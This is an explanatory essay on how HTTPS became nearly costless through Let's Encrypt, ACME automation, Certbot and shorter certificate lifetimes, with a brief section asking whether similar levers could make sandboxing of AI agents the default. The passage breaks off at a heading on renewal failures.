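# HTTPS by default: how web encryption became nearly costless, and what carries over to isolating AI agents

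## What encrypting a website used to cost

HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol, is the set of rules by which a browser requests a web page and a server sends it back. It does not encrypt anything. HTTPS runs the same protocol over an encrypted connection and has the browser check which website it has reached. Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords, and for two decades most of the web did without it. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), a history co-written by several founders of the free certificate service, reports that browsers opened 30–45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015. Four years later that share had roughly doubled, to 72–95%.

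### One page visit

Suppose someone in a café opens a page about a medical condition on a hospital's website. Over plain HTTP, the browser's request travels to the hospital's server as readable text, through the café's router, the internet provider's equipment and any other networks along the way. Anyone who controls one of those machines can see which page the visitor wants, what they type into a form, and their cookies, the small tokens a site uses to recognise someone who has logged in. An eavesdropper who copies a login cookie can often act as that person on the site.

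The same people can also change what comes back. Aas and colleagues mention internet providers that inserted their own advertisements into pages and network devices that added malicious code. The visitor has no good way to notice, because plain HTTP doesn't check that the page that arrived is the one the server sent.

An HTTPS connection begins with a handshake, a short exchange between browser and server that follows TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that sets up and protects the encrypted connection. The server sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given domain name. The browser then checks that the name matches the site the visitor requested, that the certificate is within its validity dates, and that the signature is valid, as *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2013) describes. The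 public key is half of a pair, and only a server that holds the other half, the private key, can complete the handshake. The two sides then share a secret and encrypt everything they send. A snoop in the café can copy the hospital's certificate, which is public, but can't complete the handshake without the private key.

Certificate authorities (CAs) are the organisations that sign certificates. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted CAs, and in 2013 practically any CA on the list could sign for any site on the web. For the basic kind of certificate, a CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain, which is called domain validation. This check doesn't establish that the business behind the domain is honest or even exists, so a fraudster who registers a lookalike name can pass it. CAs also sold more expensive certificates for which they inspected company documents,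 but visitors did not notice the difference.

HTTPS also hides less than people tend to assume. *Policy to Require Secure Connections across Federal Websites and Web Services* (Scott, 2015) ordered US federal agencies to adopt HTTPS by the end of 2016 and described its limits. The domain name and numerical address stay visible, and the size of a page or the time someone spends on a site can reveal information. The IAB, a board that oversees the internet's technical architecture, gave the invented address hiv.cdc.gov as an example of a name that would reveal too much on its own. HTTPS also doesn't help if someone has broken into the server. The snoop in the café still learns which hospital's site the visitor opened, but not which condition they looked up.

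Most of this protection goes to the visitor, while the site owner does the work and pays the bills. In a December 2014 mailing-list discussion of *Transitioning the Web to HTTPS*, David Singer of Apple complained that owners saw major costs and little or no benefit. Someone replied that owners gain too, since networks can no longer swap out their advertisements, for example. That is true, but most owners would never have seen that benefit on a bill. There were still many barriers to HTTPS in early 2015, when the architecture group of the W3C, the web's main standards body, called in *Securing the Web* for their removal "where feasible".

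### Money

Website owners had to pay for a certificate every year. Aas and colleagues collected mid-2015 prices from the five largest certificate authorities that charged for certificates. A single-domain certificate covers one site name, while a wildcard certificate covers all the subdomains of a domain, such as shop.example.org and mail.example.org.

| Certificate authority | One domain, one year | Wildcard, one year |
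|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | $69 | $332 |
| Comodo | $76 | $404 |
| GeoTrust | $149 | $499 |
| DigiCert | $195 | $595 |
| Symantec | $399 | $1,999 |
| Average | $178 | $766 |

Symantec's prices raise both averages considerably, and a buyer who shopped around could pay $69. Browsers treated all domain-validated certificates the same, so paying the extra $330 for Symantec's made no difference to a visitor's browser. Symantec also charged $597 more per year for a certificate on a newer type of key. A bank could easily afford any of these prices, but they were a significant expense for a hobby site that earned nothing. An organisation with dozens of site names paid many times over or bought the wildcard.

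A CA called StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to revoke them, which means cancelling them before they expire. The fee became a problem when Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, forced many sites to revoke their certificates at once. Durumeric and colleagues put StartCom's market share in 2013 at 2.56%, after a year in which it grew by about a third. If price had been the main obstacle, a free product should have done better. Turning commercial sites away may have kept StartCom's share down, but the low figure still suggests that price was only part of the problem.

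### Labour

The rest of the trouble began with getting hold of the certificate. An administrator in 2015 had to:

1. realise that the site needed a certificate, and choose one from a confusing market;
2. generate a pair of keys on the server;
3. write a certificate signing request, a block of text containing the public key and the domain name;
4. send it to the CA, pay, and prove control of the domain;
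5. wait, sometimes for days;
6. install the certificate, along with the chain of further certificates that links it to a CA on the browser's list, and change the server's settings to use it;
7. repeat most of this every year or so, before the certificate expired.

Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *I Have No Idea What I’m Doing*, watched people attempt the middle of this list. They recruited students who had completed security courses, gave them a quiz based on job advertisements for system administrators, and invited the best scorers. Twenty-eight came, 17 of whom had configured TLS before. In December 2015, each had a two-hour session to secure a server running Apache, then the most common web server software, for an imaginary company facing a security audit. The researchers built a mock CA with a very simple web form. They took notes as the participants thought aloud, then graded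 each server against the criteria of the Qualys SSL Test, which professional auditors use on live sites.

Four of the 28 participants never got a valid set-up, and one of them said, "I have absolutely no idea what I'm doing." Another four earned an A. Most of the others got a B, usually because their server did not send the full chain of certificates. Nineteen had to write the signing request at least twice, usually because they had filled in the domain name field incorrectly. Six made a self-signed certificate, one that no CA has vouched for, and tried to upload that instead. Participants opened an average of 60 websites each while looking for instructions, and one who earned an A opened 147.

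The participants were students, and the researchers had told them to make the server as secure as possible, a higher standard than many small businesses would set. In other ways the lab task was easier than the real one. Nobody had to compare prices, pay, wait days for an answer or keep an old site working during the change, and the sessions ended long before any renewal. The researchers also interviewed seven security auditors, who said that real servers were often weakly configured and that administrators had too little time to learn the subject. The study is therefore probably roughly accurate for the part of the job it covered. But some of the participants' difficulties came from choosing encryption settings and from the layout of Apache's configuration files, and a free certificate would change neither.

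Servers on the open internet had similar faults. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the public IPv4 address space 110 times between June 2012 and August 2013 and collected the certificates that servers returned. In their representative scan, from March 2013, 12.7% of the machines with a certificate from a trusted CA served it in a way that would cause errors in at least one modern browser. Most of these had either a missing chain (6.3% of machines) or an expired certificate (5.8%).

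About 87% of the machines in the same study had a working certificate configuration. The study classed 45% as "optimally configured", and another 42.2% sent a certificate that the browser didn't need, which slows the connection a little but doesn't harm security. Aas and colleagues read the study harshly when they cite it as showing that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured.

The figure for missed renewals is more reliable. Roughly 20% of expiring certificates were still on their servers after the expiry date. The scans covered every address, not just popular sites, so some of those servers may have been forgotten machines with no visitors, and the rate among sites that people used was perhaps lower. Visitors to a site with an expired certificate saw a browser warning before they could reach any part of it. Browsers at the time did not warn about plain HTTP sites, so an owner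 who adopted HTTPS and forgot to renew looked worse than one who had never adopted it.

### Speed

Encryption also made pages load more slowly. In the versions of TLS then in use, a full handshake added two round trips (the time for a message to reach the server and be answered) before the page could start to load. Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014), in *The Cost of the “S” in HTTPS*, loaded the 500 most popular sites 20 times over HTTP and over HTTPS. HTTPS added more than half a second for about 90% of the sites on a 3G mobile connection and for 40% on fibre. Some sites served pages with fewer items over HTTPS, so the test may understate the delay for identical pages.

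Site owners also worried about the load encryption put on their servers. This worry was mostly out of date by 2015, and Gmail's engineers had already reported that TLS took less than 1% of their machines' processor time. But an auditor whom Krombholz and colleagues interviewed in April 2016 was still hearing this worry from companies.

### Breakage

For a large old site, the worst problem with switching to HTTPS was that it broke pages. A modern page combines images, scripts, fonts and advertisements, many of them from other companies' servers. If the page itself arrives over HTTPS but one script comes over plain HTTP, anyone on the network path can alter that script and use it to change the page. Engineers call this mixed content, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2015) argued that it makes a site only as secure as its weakest part. Browsers responded by refusing to load many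 such items, which protected visitors but left pages with missing parts.

Gaynor, in *The State of the News and TLS*, checked ten large American newspapers at the end of 2014. Nine had no TLS. The tenth, the Daily News, was reachable over HTTPS but displayed badly because the browser blocked its insecure parts. The same kind of blocking affected HTTPS Everywhere, a browser extension that switched visitors to the encrypted version of a site. Its volunteer developers had to disable thousands of their rules because the upgraded pages broke, according to a message in the Tor developers' thread *HTTPS Everywhere harmful*.

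The repair was slow, manual work. When the Washington Post moved to HTTPS in 2015, the engineer who led the job told Nieman Lab (2015) that his team had no real help or model to follow, since no other organisation that had switched had a comparable archive. The Post had still not finished by April 2016, when Nieman Lab (2016) described the same job at Wired, whose articles went back more than 20 years and had passed through several publishing systems. Wired had to audit its entire codebase. *Why Wired is switching to HTTPS* (Roush, 2016) reports that the work took roughly 160 hours over three months and involved people from five departments, with advertising the biggest headache. At an assumed $50 an hour, that labour would cost $8,000, enough to buy the average single-domain certificate for about 45 years.

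Encryption permanently ended some services that depended on reading web traffic. Internet providers and mobile carriers had kept copies of popular pages close to their customers, compressed images for slow connections, and filtered out viruses and unwanted content. Naylor and colleagues found that one European mobile carrier had served about 15% of requests from its stored copies.

The obstacles to HTTPS varied greatly by site. A free certificate would have removed much of what stopped a small blog, but it would have saved Wired almost none of its three months of work.

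### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as running commands, reading files or calling web services. Isolation means limiting the files, networks and credentials an agent can reach, with the limits enforced outside the model. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that enforces those limits on whatever runs inside it. Many agents rely instead, or as well, on permission prompts, which are requests for a person to approve the agent's next action. One reason to want firmer limits is prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent follow them. Isolation brings burdens much like those of HTTPS in 2015. Somebody has to work out the limits and keep them up to date, the sandbox can slow the work down, and an agent may fail at a task because it cannot reach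 a file or website it needs. On the web, free automated certificates, automatic renewal, faster handshakes and platforms that took over the work reduced such burdens, while browser makers made it more awkward to go without encryption. Each of these was a lever, a change that made a protection cheaper or easier to use, or made it harder to go without. Could the same levers make isolation cheap and easy enough to be the default for agents?

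## How a certificate is issued without a human

Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority (CA), opened to the public on 3 December 2015. Its staff take no part in issuing individual certificates. A program on the website's server requests the certificate, and a program at the CA checks the request and signs the certificate. Both programs follow ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment), a protocol that the Let's Encrypt team first designed for its own service. The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, made a revised version a standard in March 2019.

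Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues set out that standard in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (2019). It replaced instructions that each CA had written for itself and applicants followed by hand. In the group's informal tests, webmasters often needed one to three hours to obtain and install a certificate. When the standard came out, the IETF advertised a secure website "in just a few seconds" (*ACME*, 2019). Both figures come from people with an interest in ACME, and neither is a controlled measurement, but the difference is so large that ACME almost certainly saves time.

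### One certificate for example.com

Suppose the owner of example.com has installed an ACME client, the program that requests certificates, on the site's only server. The client then obtains a certificate as follows.

1. The client generates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the CA. This pair is the account. There is no password, and contact details are optional. The client signs every later message with the private key.
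2. The client sends an order, which lists the names the certificate should cover. Here there is only one, example.com.
3. The CA replies with a deadline and opens an authorisation for each name, which is a record of whether this account controls the name. The record starts out as "pending".
4. The CA generates a token, a random string too long to guess, and offers a choice of challenges. A challenge is a task that only someone in control of the domain should be able to complete.
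5. The client picks the HTTP challenge. It creates a file on the website, in a folder that the standard reserves for this purpose (`/.well-known/acme-challenge/`), and tells the CA that the file is ready.
6. The CA requests the file from example.com, as any visitor could, and compares its contents with the value it expects. If they match, the CA marks the authorisation "valid". If the file is missing, the CA can try again a few seconds later.
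7. The client generates a separate pair of keys for the website and sends a signing request with the public key and the domain name.
8. The CA checks that the signing request names exactly the same domains as the order, signs the certificate, and makes it available for the client to download.

This removes two mistakes that were common in the laboratory study by Krombholz and colleagues. The client copies the domain name from the order into the signing request, and ACME's default download includes the chain of further certificates in the same file as the site's own certificate.

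The file in step 5 contains more than the token. The client adds a fingerprint of the account's public key, which is a short string that it computes from the key with a standard formula:

`file contents = token + "." + fingerprint(account public key)`

The fingerprint stops an attacker from using the owner's client to claim the domain. Suppose Mallory controls a machine that passes messages between the client and the CA. This could happen if the CA rents servers from another company to stand in front of its own. When the owner orders a certificate, Mallory holds the order back and places the same order from her own account. The CA sends her a token, and she passes it on to the owner's client. If the file contained only the token, the client would publish it, the CA would find it on example.com, and the CA would conclude that Mallory's account controls the domain. But the client adds the fingerprint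 of the owner's key, which it computes itself. The CA expects the fingerprint of Mallory's key, so the check fails.

The account key needs better protection than the website's private key. Someone who steals the website's key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. Someone who steals the account key can order new certificates for any domain name the account has already proved it controls, revoke the existing ones, and replace the account key so that the owner loses access.

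ACME also automates revocation. The account that ordered a certificate can revoke it, as can any other account that proves control of the same names and anyone who holds the certificate's private key. A stranger who finds a leaked key online can therefore have the certificate revoked without tracking down the owner.

### What each challenge proves

Let's Encrypt completed 266 million successful challenges in the 90 days before 22 September 2019. Aas and colleagues give the share of each type:

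| Challenge | What the applicant does | Where it fits | Share, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | Puts a file on the website | A site on one server | 86% |
| DNS | Adds a record to the domain's DNS entries | Wildcard certificates, machines that outsiders can't reach | 13% |
| TLS-ALPN | Answers a special TLS connection | Equipment that handles encryption for other servers | 0.3% |

The HTTP challenge shows that the applicant can put a file on the machine that answers for example.com. This is easy on a single server, but if several servers share the site's traffic, the file has to be on all of them because the CA's request might reach any of them. Let's Encrypt doesn't accept this challenge for wildcard certificates, because a file on one site doesn't show that the applicant controls every other name under the domain.

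For those, it requires the DNS challenge. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory browsers use to turn a name into a numerical address. The applicant publishes a text record under `_acme-challenge.example.com` with a value computed from the token and the account key, and the CA looks it up. Someone who can edit a domain's DNS records could create any subdomain and obtain a certificate for it, so this is good evidence of control over the whole domain. The website doesn't need to be reachable from the public internet.

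The drawback is that the ACME client needs a password or key that lets it edit the domain's DNS records. Writing for Let's Encrypt in *DNS-PERSIST-01*, Frank (2026) says that organisations often end up with copies of these credentials throughout the systems that obtain and renew their certificates, which gives an attacker more places to steal them from. The client also has to wait for each new record to spread through the DNS, and large organisations may change their records many times a day.

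TLS-ALPN runs the check inside the TLS handshake. The CA connects to the server with a label that marks the connection as an ACME check, and the server responds with a self-signed certificate that contains the expected value. This method suits a load balancer, which accepts encrypted connections and divides the traffic among the servers behind it, because the load balancer can answer the check itself. Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types* advises most people not to use TLS-ALPN.

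A newer method, DNS-PERSIST-01, would remove the need for repeated DNS changes. As Frank describes it, the owner publishes one lasting record under `_validation-persist.example.com` that names a CA and a single account at that CA. The CA can then accept orders from that account as long as the record remains valid. By default the record covers only the exact name and never expires, but the owner can extend it to subdomains and wildcards or set an end date. Nobody needs the DNS credentials after the first edit, so the owner can keep them somewhere safer. However, a stolen account key becomes more dangerous, because whoever holds it can keep requesting certificates under the existing record.

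The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on certificate rules, approved the method unanimously in October 2025. Twenty-six CAs and three makers of browsers or other software that relies on certificates voted for it, according to *ACME Persistent DNS Challenge Update* (Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter, 2025). Let's Encrypt aimed to offer it on live sites by mid-2026.

In April 2026 members of the IETF group that maintains ACME discussed a new form of the attack with the intercepted order, in which an attacker tricks a domain owner into using a fake ACME server. The fake server could supply the address of the attacker's own account at a real CA, and the owner's client would publish that address in the domain's lasting record. The attacker could then order certificates for the domain. Aaron (2026), writing for Let's Encrypt, pointed out that the HTTP challenge already blocks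 this attack because the client computes the fingerprint itself, while the new lasting record contains no such fingerprint. He supported a proposal to add the account's key to the record.

Someone who appears to speak for Let's Encrypt later wrote on its forum, in the thread *Dns-persist-01 deployment status and timeline*, that the CA would not deploy the method until the group had settled the issue. In late August, Yoni D asked the developers of the firewall software pfSense, in *ACME*, to support the method, and one of them replied that he could find it only on Let's Encrypt's test system. The industry had approved the method ten months earlier, but website owners were still waiting for it.

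### What Certbot adds

After the certificate arrives, somebody still has to set up the web server to use it, which participants in the Krombholz study had found hard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote Certbot to do that work as well and released it along with Let's Encrypt.

One part of Certbot completes the challenge, which it can do by putting the file on the website or editing the DNS entries at common providers such as Amazon. Certbot's documentation also describes a manual mode, in which a person makes the change by following the program's instructions. Another part of Certbot rewrites the server's configuration files to use the new certificate with recommended encryption settings. If experts later find that one of those settings is unsafe, a Certbot update can change it on servers that are already running.

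Aas and colleagues count web server configuration files among the hardest problems Certbot's developers faced. Apache and Nginx, two of the most widely used web servers, had no interface for other programs to read or change their settings, and neither had a fully specified configuration language. Certbot therefore has to interpret files that people wrote by hand. It runs checks after each change and undoes the change if a check fails, but a server can pass them and still behave in a way its owner did not intend.

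Certbot would probably have spared the study's participants most of their trouble, since it handles the signing request, the certificate chain and the server's settings. But the researchers didn't test it, and it could still fail on a real server with an unusual set-up. An administrator also has to know Certbot exists and decide to run it. Certbot also can't fix mixed content on a large old site such as Wired's.

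In December 2018 and January 2019, half of the internet addresses that contacted Let's Encrypt for certificates used Certbot, but they obtained only 16% of the certificates, covering 11% of the domain names. Certbot was evidently popular with people who ran one or two of their own servers, while hosting companies used other software to obtain certificates for far more names.

Some web servers have a built-in ACME client. Caddy obtains and renews certificates without any request from the administrator, and nearly all sites that run on it use HTTPS. People who care about encryption may be more likely to choose Caddy, so the built-in client may not fully explain why HTTPS is so common on those sites. Aas and colleagues would like the makers of other servers to build in a client too, or at least to provide secure defaults that an outside program doesn't have to correct.

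### Free because automatic, automatic because free

StartCom had offered free certificates since 2011, and other CAs had automated parts of the process. Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt succeeded because it was the first to combine free certificates with full automation, and that neither works well without the other.

A free CA needs automation because no donor would pay the wages of enough people to issue its certificates by hand. At its busiest, Let's Encrypt issued more than a million certificates in a day. If an employee spent only five minutes on each, a million certificates would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt had 13 full-time staff in May 2019.

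Let's Encrypt issues certificates only through its ACME software. Employees can't create one manually or make exceptions, so a fraudster can't get a certificate by persuading one of them. Human error had caused many of the industry's wrongly issued certificates in the past.

Automation also needs free certificates, because payment brings people back into the process. A program can place a paid order, and Barnes and colleagues allow for a client that asks for payment details. But somebody has to approve the expense and enter a card number, and once the card expires, the next order fails, perhaps long after everyone has forgotten about it. A hosting company that wanted to encrypt a million customers' sites would have had to buy a million certificates or persuade a million customers to pay.

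Paid certificates can also be issued automatically. A large company could automate its orders from a commercial CA and settle a monthly bill, and ACME has a feature that links an ACME account to a customer's existing account with the CA. The need to pay matters most to owners of small sites and to hosting companies whose customers have never thought about encryption, and these were the people who had mostly gone without HTTPS.

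Let's Encrypt would still have failed if its certificates had worked only in new browsers. They worked in nearly every browser from the start because IdenTrust, a CA that the major browsers already trusted, vouched for them. A rival scheme called DANE lacked this compatibility. It lets an owner publish information about the site's key in the DNS, where a browser could check it. Its designers published the standard in 2012, three years before Let's Encrypt opened, but by 2019 no major browser supported it and almost no websites used it. Neither browser makers nor site owners had a reason to adopt it before the other group did.

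### How someone else can pass the check

A CA has to check a new site before the site has a certificate, so it can't use one to confirm that it has reached the right server. The connection is as open to interference as one that loads the hospital page over plain HTTP in a café, and anyone who can answer in the site's place can pass the check.

Shared hosting caused the earliest problems. A hosting company may keep many customers' sites on one server, and Let's Encrypt's designers twice made wrong assumptions about how such a server behaves. The first version of the HTTP challenge allowed the CA to fetch the file over HTTPS. In 2015 Kasten and Eckersley, two of the designers, noticed that if a visitor requested an HTTPS page from a site that had no HTTPS, Apache sent the page from whichever HTTPS site came first in its configuration. The customer who owned that first site could have passed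 the check for other customers. The CA now has to fetch the file over plain HTTP.

The TLS-SNI challenge had a more serious flaw. For this challenge, the CA invented a random name that ended in `.acme.invalid`, connected to the applicant's server, and requested the certificate for the invented name. If the server returned a certificate with that name in it, the applicant passed. This was safe only if hosting companies stopped customers from uploading certificates for names that weren't theirs. Early in 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén showed that many did not. An attacker could:

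1. open an account with the company that hosted the victim's site, so that both sites were on the same server;
2. order a certificate for the victim's domain and learn the invented name;
3. make a certificate for the invented name and upload it to the attacker's own hosting account;
4. wait for the CA to connect to the victim's address and request the invented name.

The server would find and return the attacker's certificate, and the CA would issue a certificate for the victim's domain even if the victim had made no mistake.

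Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge as soon as it learned of the problem. It then let a short list of hosting companies that did not have the flaw keep using it for a while before retiring it altogether. TLS-ALPN replaced it and closed the gap in two ways. The CA requests the applicant's real domain name, and, as Let's Encrypt explains, only a server whose software supports the challenge will respond to the special label. So an ordinary shared server that just looks up uploaded certificates won't pass by accident.

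Barnes and colleagues list other ways the wrong person could get a certificate for a site. Some servers allow ordinary users to write to the folder where the challenge file goes. Some owners forward every unknown address to another site, whose operator could then answer the challenge. Nothing can stop a dishonest hosting company from obtaining a certificate for a site it hosts, because whatever the company serves under that name is, to the rest of the internet, the real site.

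An attacker can also interfere with the route between the CA and the server. Network operators use BGP (Border Gateway Protocol) to announce which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. Suppose an attacker orders a certificate for example.com and diverts the route while the CA makes its check. The CA's request reaches the attacker's machine, which returns the right file. The account fingerprint doesn't help, because the attacker's own account placed the order. Once the CA issues the certificate, the attacker can restore the route and impersonate example.com later with a certificate that browsers accept.

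A false route often affects only part of the internet, so Barnes and colleagues recommended that CAs make the same check from several places. In 2019 Let's Encrypt was still experimenting with this. It tested control of a domain from several separate networks at once and issued a certificate only if a strong majority of the tests succeeded. In June 2024 it posted a notice about a change in the order of these checks, which suggests they had become part of its normal service.

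Checking from several places makes a local attack much harder, but it doesn't help if every route leads to the attacker. Someone who has broken into the account that manages the domain's DNS entries can send all the CA's requests to a false server, and so can someone who controls the equipment directly in front of the real server. Owners can partly protect themselves with a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domain. They can also watch Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of new certificates, and react when one appears that they didn't order, though the attacker already has it by then.

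Letting an owner who has passed the check once switch to something stronger, such as a key that the CA must see before it issues another certificate, risks locking the owner out. Aas and colleagues worry that an owner who loses the key could no longer get a certificate. An attacker who briefly controlled the domain could also register their own key and prevent the owner from getting one.

These weaknesses predate automation. CAs that worked by hand accepted a file on the website or a record in the DNS as proof, and often just a reply to an email. ACME has also had more scrutiny than those procedures did. Bhargavan and two co-authors built a mathematical model of the protocol and showed that it held up against stronger attackers than the older procedures addressed. They also found some subtle faults, which the designers corrected before ACME became a standard. The remaining danger lies in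 the servers and networks that the check relies on, which ACME's designers could not fix.

### The objection about phishing

Aas and colleagues report that the most common complaint about Let's Encrypt concerned phishing, in which a criminal copies a bank's or shop's website to collect passwords. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2019, and many had certificates from Let's Encrypt. The criminals could get certificates without cheating because they controlled the lookalike names they had registered, and visitors then had an encrypted connection to the criminal's site.

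Some critics wanted CAs to refuse such sites. Let's Encrypt replied that a certificate shows control of a domain name and that a CA is in no position to judge what a site contains. A criminal can get a certificate for an empty page and add the fake login form an hour later. A CA also has to grant or refuse a certificate for a whole domain. If one advertisement on a news site carried malicious code, the CA would have to cut off the entire site or do nothing. Browser makers, by contrast, can block a single page and update their warnings continuously. Let's Encrypt did check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates for a time, but it later stopped.

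This answer works well for content but less well for names, since the CA sees the name before it issues anything, and some phishing names are blatant. Barnes and colleagues say a CA might want to check for known phishing domains before it issues a certificate, so ACME leaves room for that check. But a list of known phishing domains can't include a name that a criminal registered this morning. A program that judged names by their spelling would have to decide whether an address containing a bank's name belonged to the bank, a critic or a thief, and its mistakes would hurt honest owners.

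Charging for certificates wouldn't have kept many criminals out either. GoDaddy charged $69 for a certificate in 2015 and others cost less, which is not much to someone who expects to steal from a bank account. Free certificates probably made phishing sites a little cheaper to run and easier to set up in large numbers. The greater harm came from visitors who thought the browser's padlock meant that a site was honest, and browser makers have since changed that symbol.

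### A fact that a machine can test

Let's Encrypt could automate everything because it checks only whether the applicant controls the domain. More expensive certificates also identify the organisation behind a site, so the CA has to decide whether the organisation's documents are genuine and whether the applicant acts for it. Somebody has to read the documents and may have to ask for more, and two careful people could disagree about the result. Let's Encrypt has never offered such certificates, partly because it could not fully automate issuing them.

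Control of a domain is much easier to establish. The CA chooses an unpredictable string and checks whether it appears in a place that only the domain's owner should be able to change. The CA can check this from outside, so it doesn't need a password for the server or any earlier dealings with the applicant.

Website owners lost little when Let's Encrypt left out the broader checks, because visitors rarely noticed them. CAs had also been testing control of domains for years before ACME, with much the same files and DNS records. ACME's designers therefore already knew what a CA should check, and had to turn a procedure that people followed by hand into one that two programs could carry out.

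## Automatic renewal and shorter certificate lifetimes

Let's Encrypt's standard certificates last 90 days, while most paid certificates in 2015 lasted a year or more. An owner who renewed them by hand would have to remember several deadlines a year, and many owners were already missing the yearly one. The ACME client also renews certificates automatically, which has made it practical for CAs to shorten lifetimes further. Automatic renewal had an unplanned test in December 2026, when doubts arose about a common type of key.

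### Why certificates expire

A certificate records what a CA found on a particular day. The owner of example.com may sell the domain a month later and still hold a working certificate for it. A thief may copy the private key from the server, or the CA may discover that it made a mistake. The cryptography also weakens over time. Early versions of TLS used 512-bit keys for RSA, an old and still common signing method. The acceptable minimum rose to 1,024 bits in 2012 and 2,048 bits in 2014, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. An expiry date limits the damage in all these cases, even if nobody has noticed the problem.

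A CA can also revoke a certificate early, but then browsers have to find out. Traditionally, a browser either downloaded the CA's list of revoked certificates or asked the CA about the site's certificate. The lists grew long, and the queries slowed pages down and showed the CA which sites people visited. If no answer came, most browsers loaded the page anyway, because otherwise an outage at a CA would have blocked every site that used its certificates. This made the query nearly useless against attackers, because someone who wants to use a stolen certificate usually has to control part of the network between the visitor and the site, and can block the query from there.

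Browser makers have since improved revocation. Mozilla's CRLite and OneCRL systems supply Firefox with revocation data in advance. Mozilla reports that they protected Firefox users within three hours of the disclosure of an incident at the CA eMudhra in November 2026. But those three hours are counted from disclosure, and a thief who copies a key without leaving a trace can use it until the certificate expires.

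Shorter lifetimes also make revocation easier, as Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* points out. Expired certificates don't need to stay on revocation lists, so the lists can be shorter. Let's Encrypt's optional six-day certificates expire so soon that they need no revocation information at all, according to its *Upcoming Features*. However, a short lifetime doesn't help much while someone who stole the key still has access to the server, since they can copy the next key too.

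*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that Let's Encrypt started with 90 days because that was short enough to push owners strongly towards automation and long enough for those who didn't automate to renew by hand. Let's Encrypt cared more about making HTTPS possible for everyone than about automation, and ACME clients were still new in 2015. Automation is far more common now, so Let's Encrypt is more comfortable with shorter lifetimes.

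### The renewal loop

Automatic renewal is a short routine that runs over and over:

1. A scheduler on the server starts the ACME client, usually once or twice a day.
2. The client checks whether each certificate is due for renewal, and stops if none is.
3. If one is due, the client places a new order, passes the CA's challenge and downloads the new certificate.
4. The client saves the new files and tells the web server to load them.
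5. If something goes wrong, the old certificate stays in place and the client tries again on its next run.

How often a client renews a certificate depends heavily on how it decides that renewal is due. For years Certbot renewed 30 days before expiry. With a 90-day certificate this meant day 60, which left a month to fix any problem. With a 45-day certificate the same rule would mean day 15, or 24 renewals a year. A six-day certificate is always within 30 days of expiry, so the client would order a new one every time it ran. Certbot's developers changed the rule in April 2025, according to its changelog. Certbot now renews when a third of the lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days.

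ACME Renewal Information (ARI) lets the CA decide when a certificate should be renewed. The client regularly requests the start and end of the renewal window from the CA and picks a random time within it, so that thousands of servers don't contact the CA at once. If the CA has to revoke a certificate early, it can make the window earlier, and the client will replace the certificate without waiting for its owner to read an email. Nobody has to update the client's settings when certificate lifetimes change, either.

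The website DevOps Daily tested renewal with real 64-day certificates from Let's Encrypt's test service (Heaton, 2026, *Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February*). Current versions of the popular clients Certbot, acme.sh and lego used ARI and renewed around day 42. The older Certbot that comes with Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used server operating system, doesn't use ARI but still renewed in time under the old 30-day rule. Some older acme.sh set-ups would have renewed only after the certificate had expired.

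### From 90 days to 45

Let's Encrypt is shortening its certificate lifetimes in stages. Clients can request a profile, a named type of certificate, so volunteers can try each change before it reaches everyone.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Let's Encrypt offers six-day certificates to anyone who wants them |
| 13 May 2026 | It offers 45-day certificates to early adopters |
| 10 February 2027 | Its default lifetime falls from 90 to 64 days |
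| 16 February 2028 | Its default lifetime falls to 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | Industry rules limit every publicly trusted certificate to 47 days |

Let's Encrypt's last 90-day certificate should expire on 11 May 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days*. Let's Encrypt won't revoke any valid certificates to speed up the change, so each site gets the shorter lifetime at its next renewal.

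For clients without ARI, Let's Encrypt recommends renewing at about two thirds of the lifetime. The number of renewals a year is then:

`renewals a year = 365 / (2/3 × lifetime in days)`

The last column below shows the labour for an organisation that renews 50 certificates by hand, assuming a practised administrator needs half an hour for each.

| Lifetime | Renewal due | Renewals a year | Days left if it fails | Hours a year for 50 certificates |
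|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day 60 | 6 | 30 | 152 |
| 64 days | Day 43 | 9 | 21 | 214 |
| 45 days | Day 30 | 12 | 15 | 304 |
| 6 days | Day 4 | 91 | 2 | 2,281 |

With certificates that lasted a year, the same work would take 25 hours a year. With 45-day certificates it takes about two months of one person's working time, and with six-day certificates it is more than a full-time job. Lapses also become more frequent. If the administrator misses one renewal in a hundred, an organisation with 50 certificates has about one lapse every two years with yearly certificates and about six a year with 45-day ones. An owner with a single site could probably manage twelve renewals a year, but nobody will want to renew a six-day certificate by hand every four days.

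Let's Encrypt is also reducing how long it relies on a domain check. Once an account has proved that it controls a domain, it can get more certificates for that domain for 30 days without another check. This authorisation reuse period will drop to 10 days in February 2027 and to 7 hours in February 2028. Sarah Gran of the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt told Help Net Security that the cut anticipates an industry limit due in 2029, and that only people who had designed their client to rely on reuse would need to change anything. Renewal will be harder for people who edit DNS records by hand, because they will need to make a new edit for practically every renewal.

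### How automatic renewal fails

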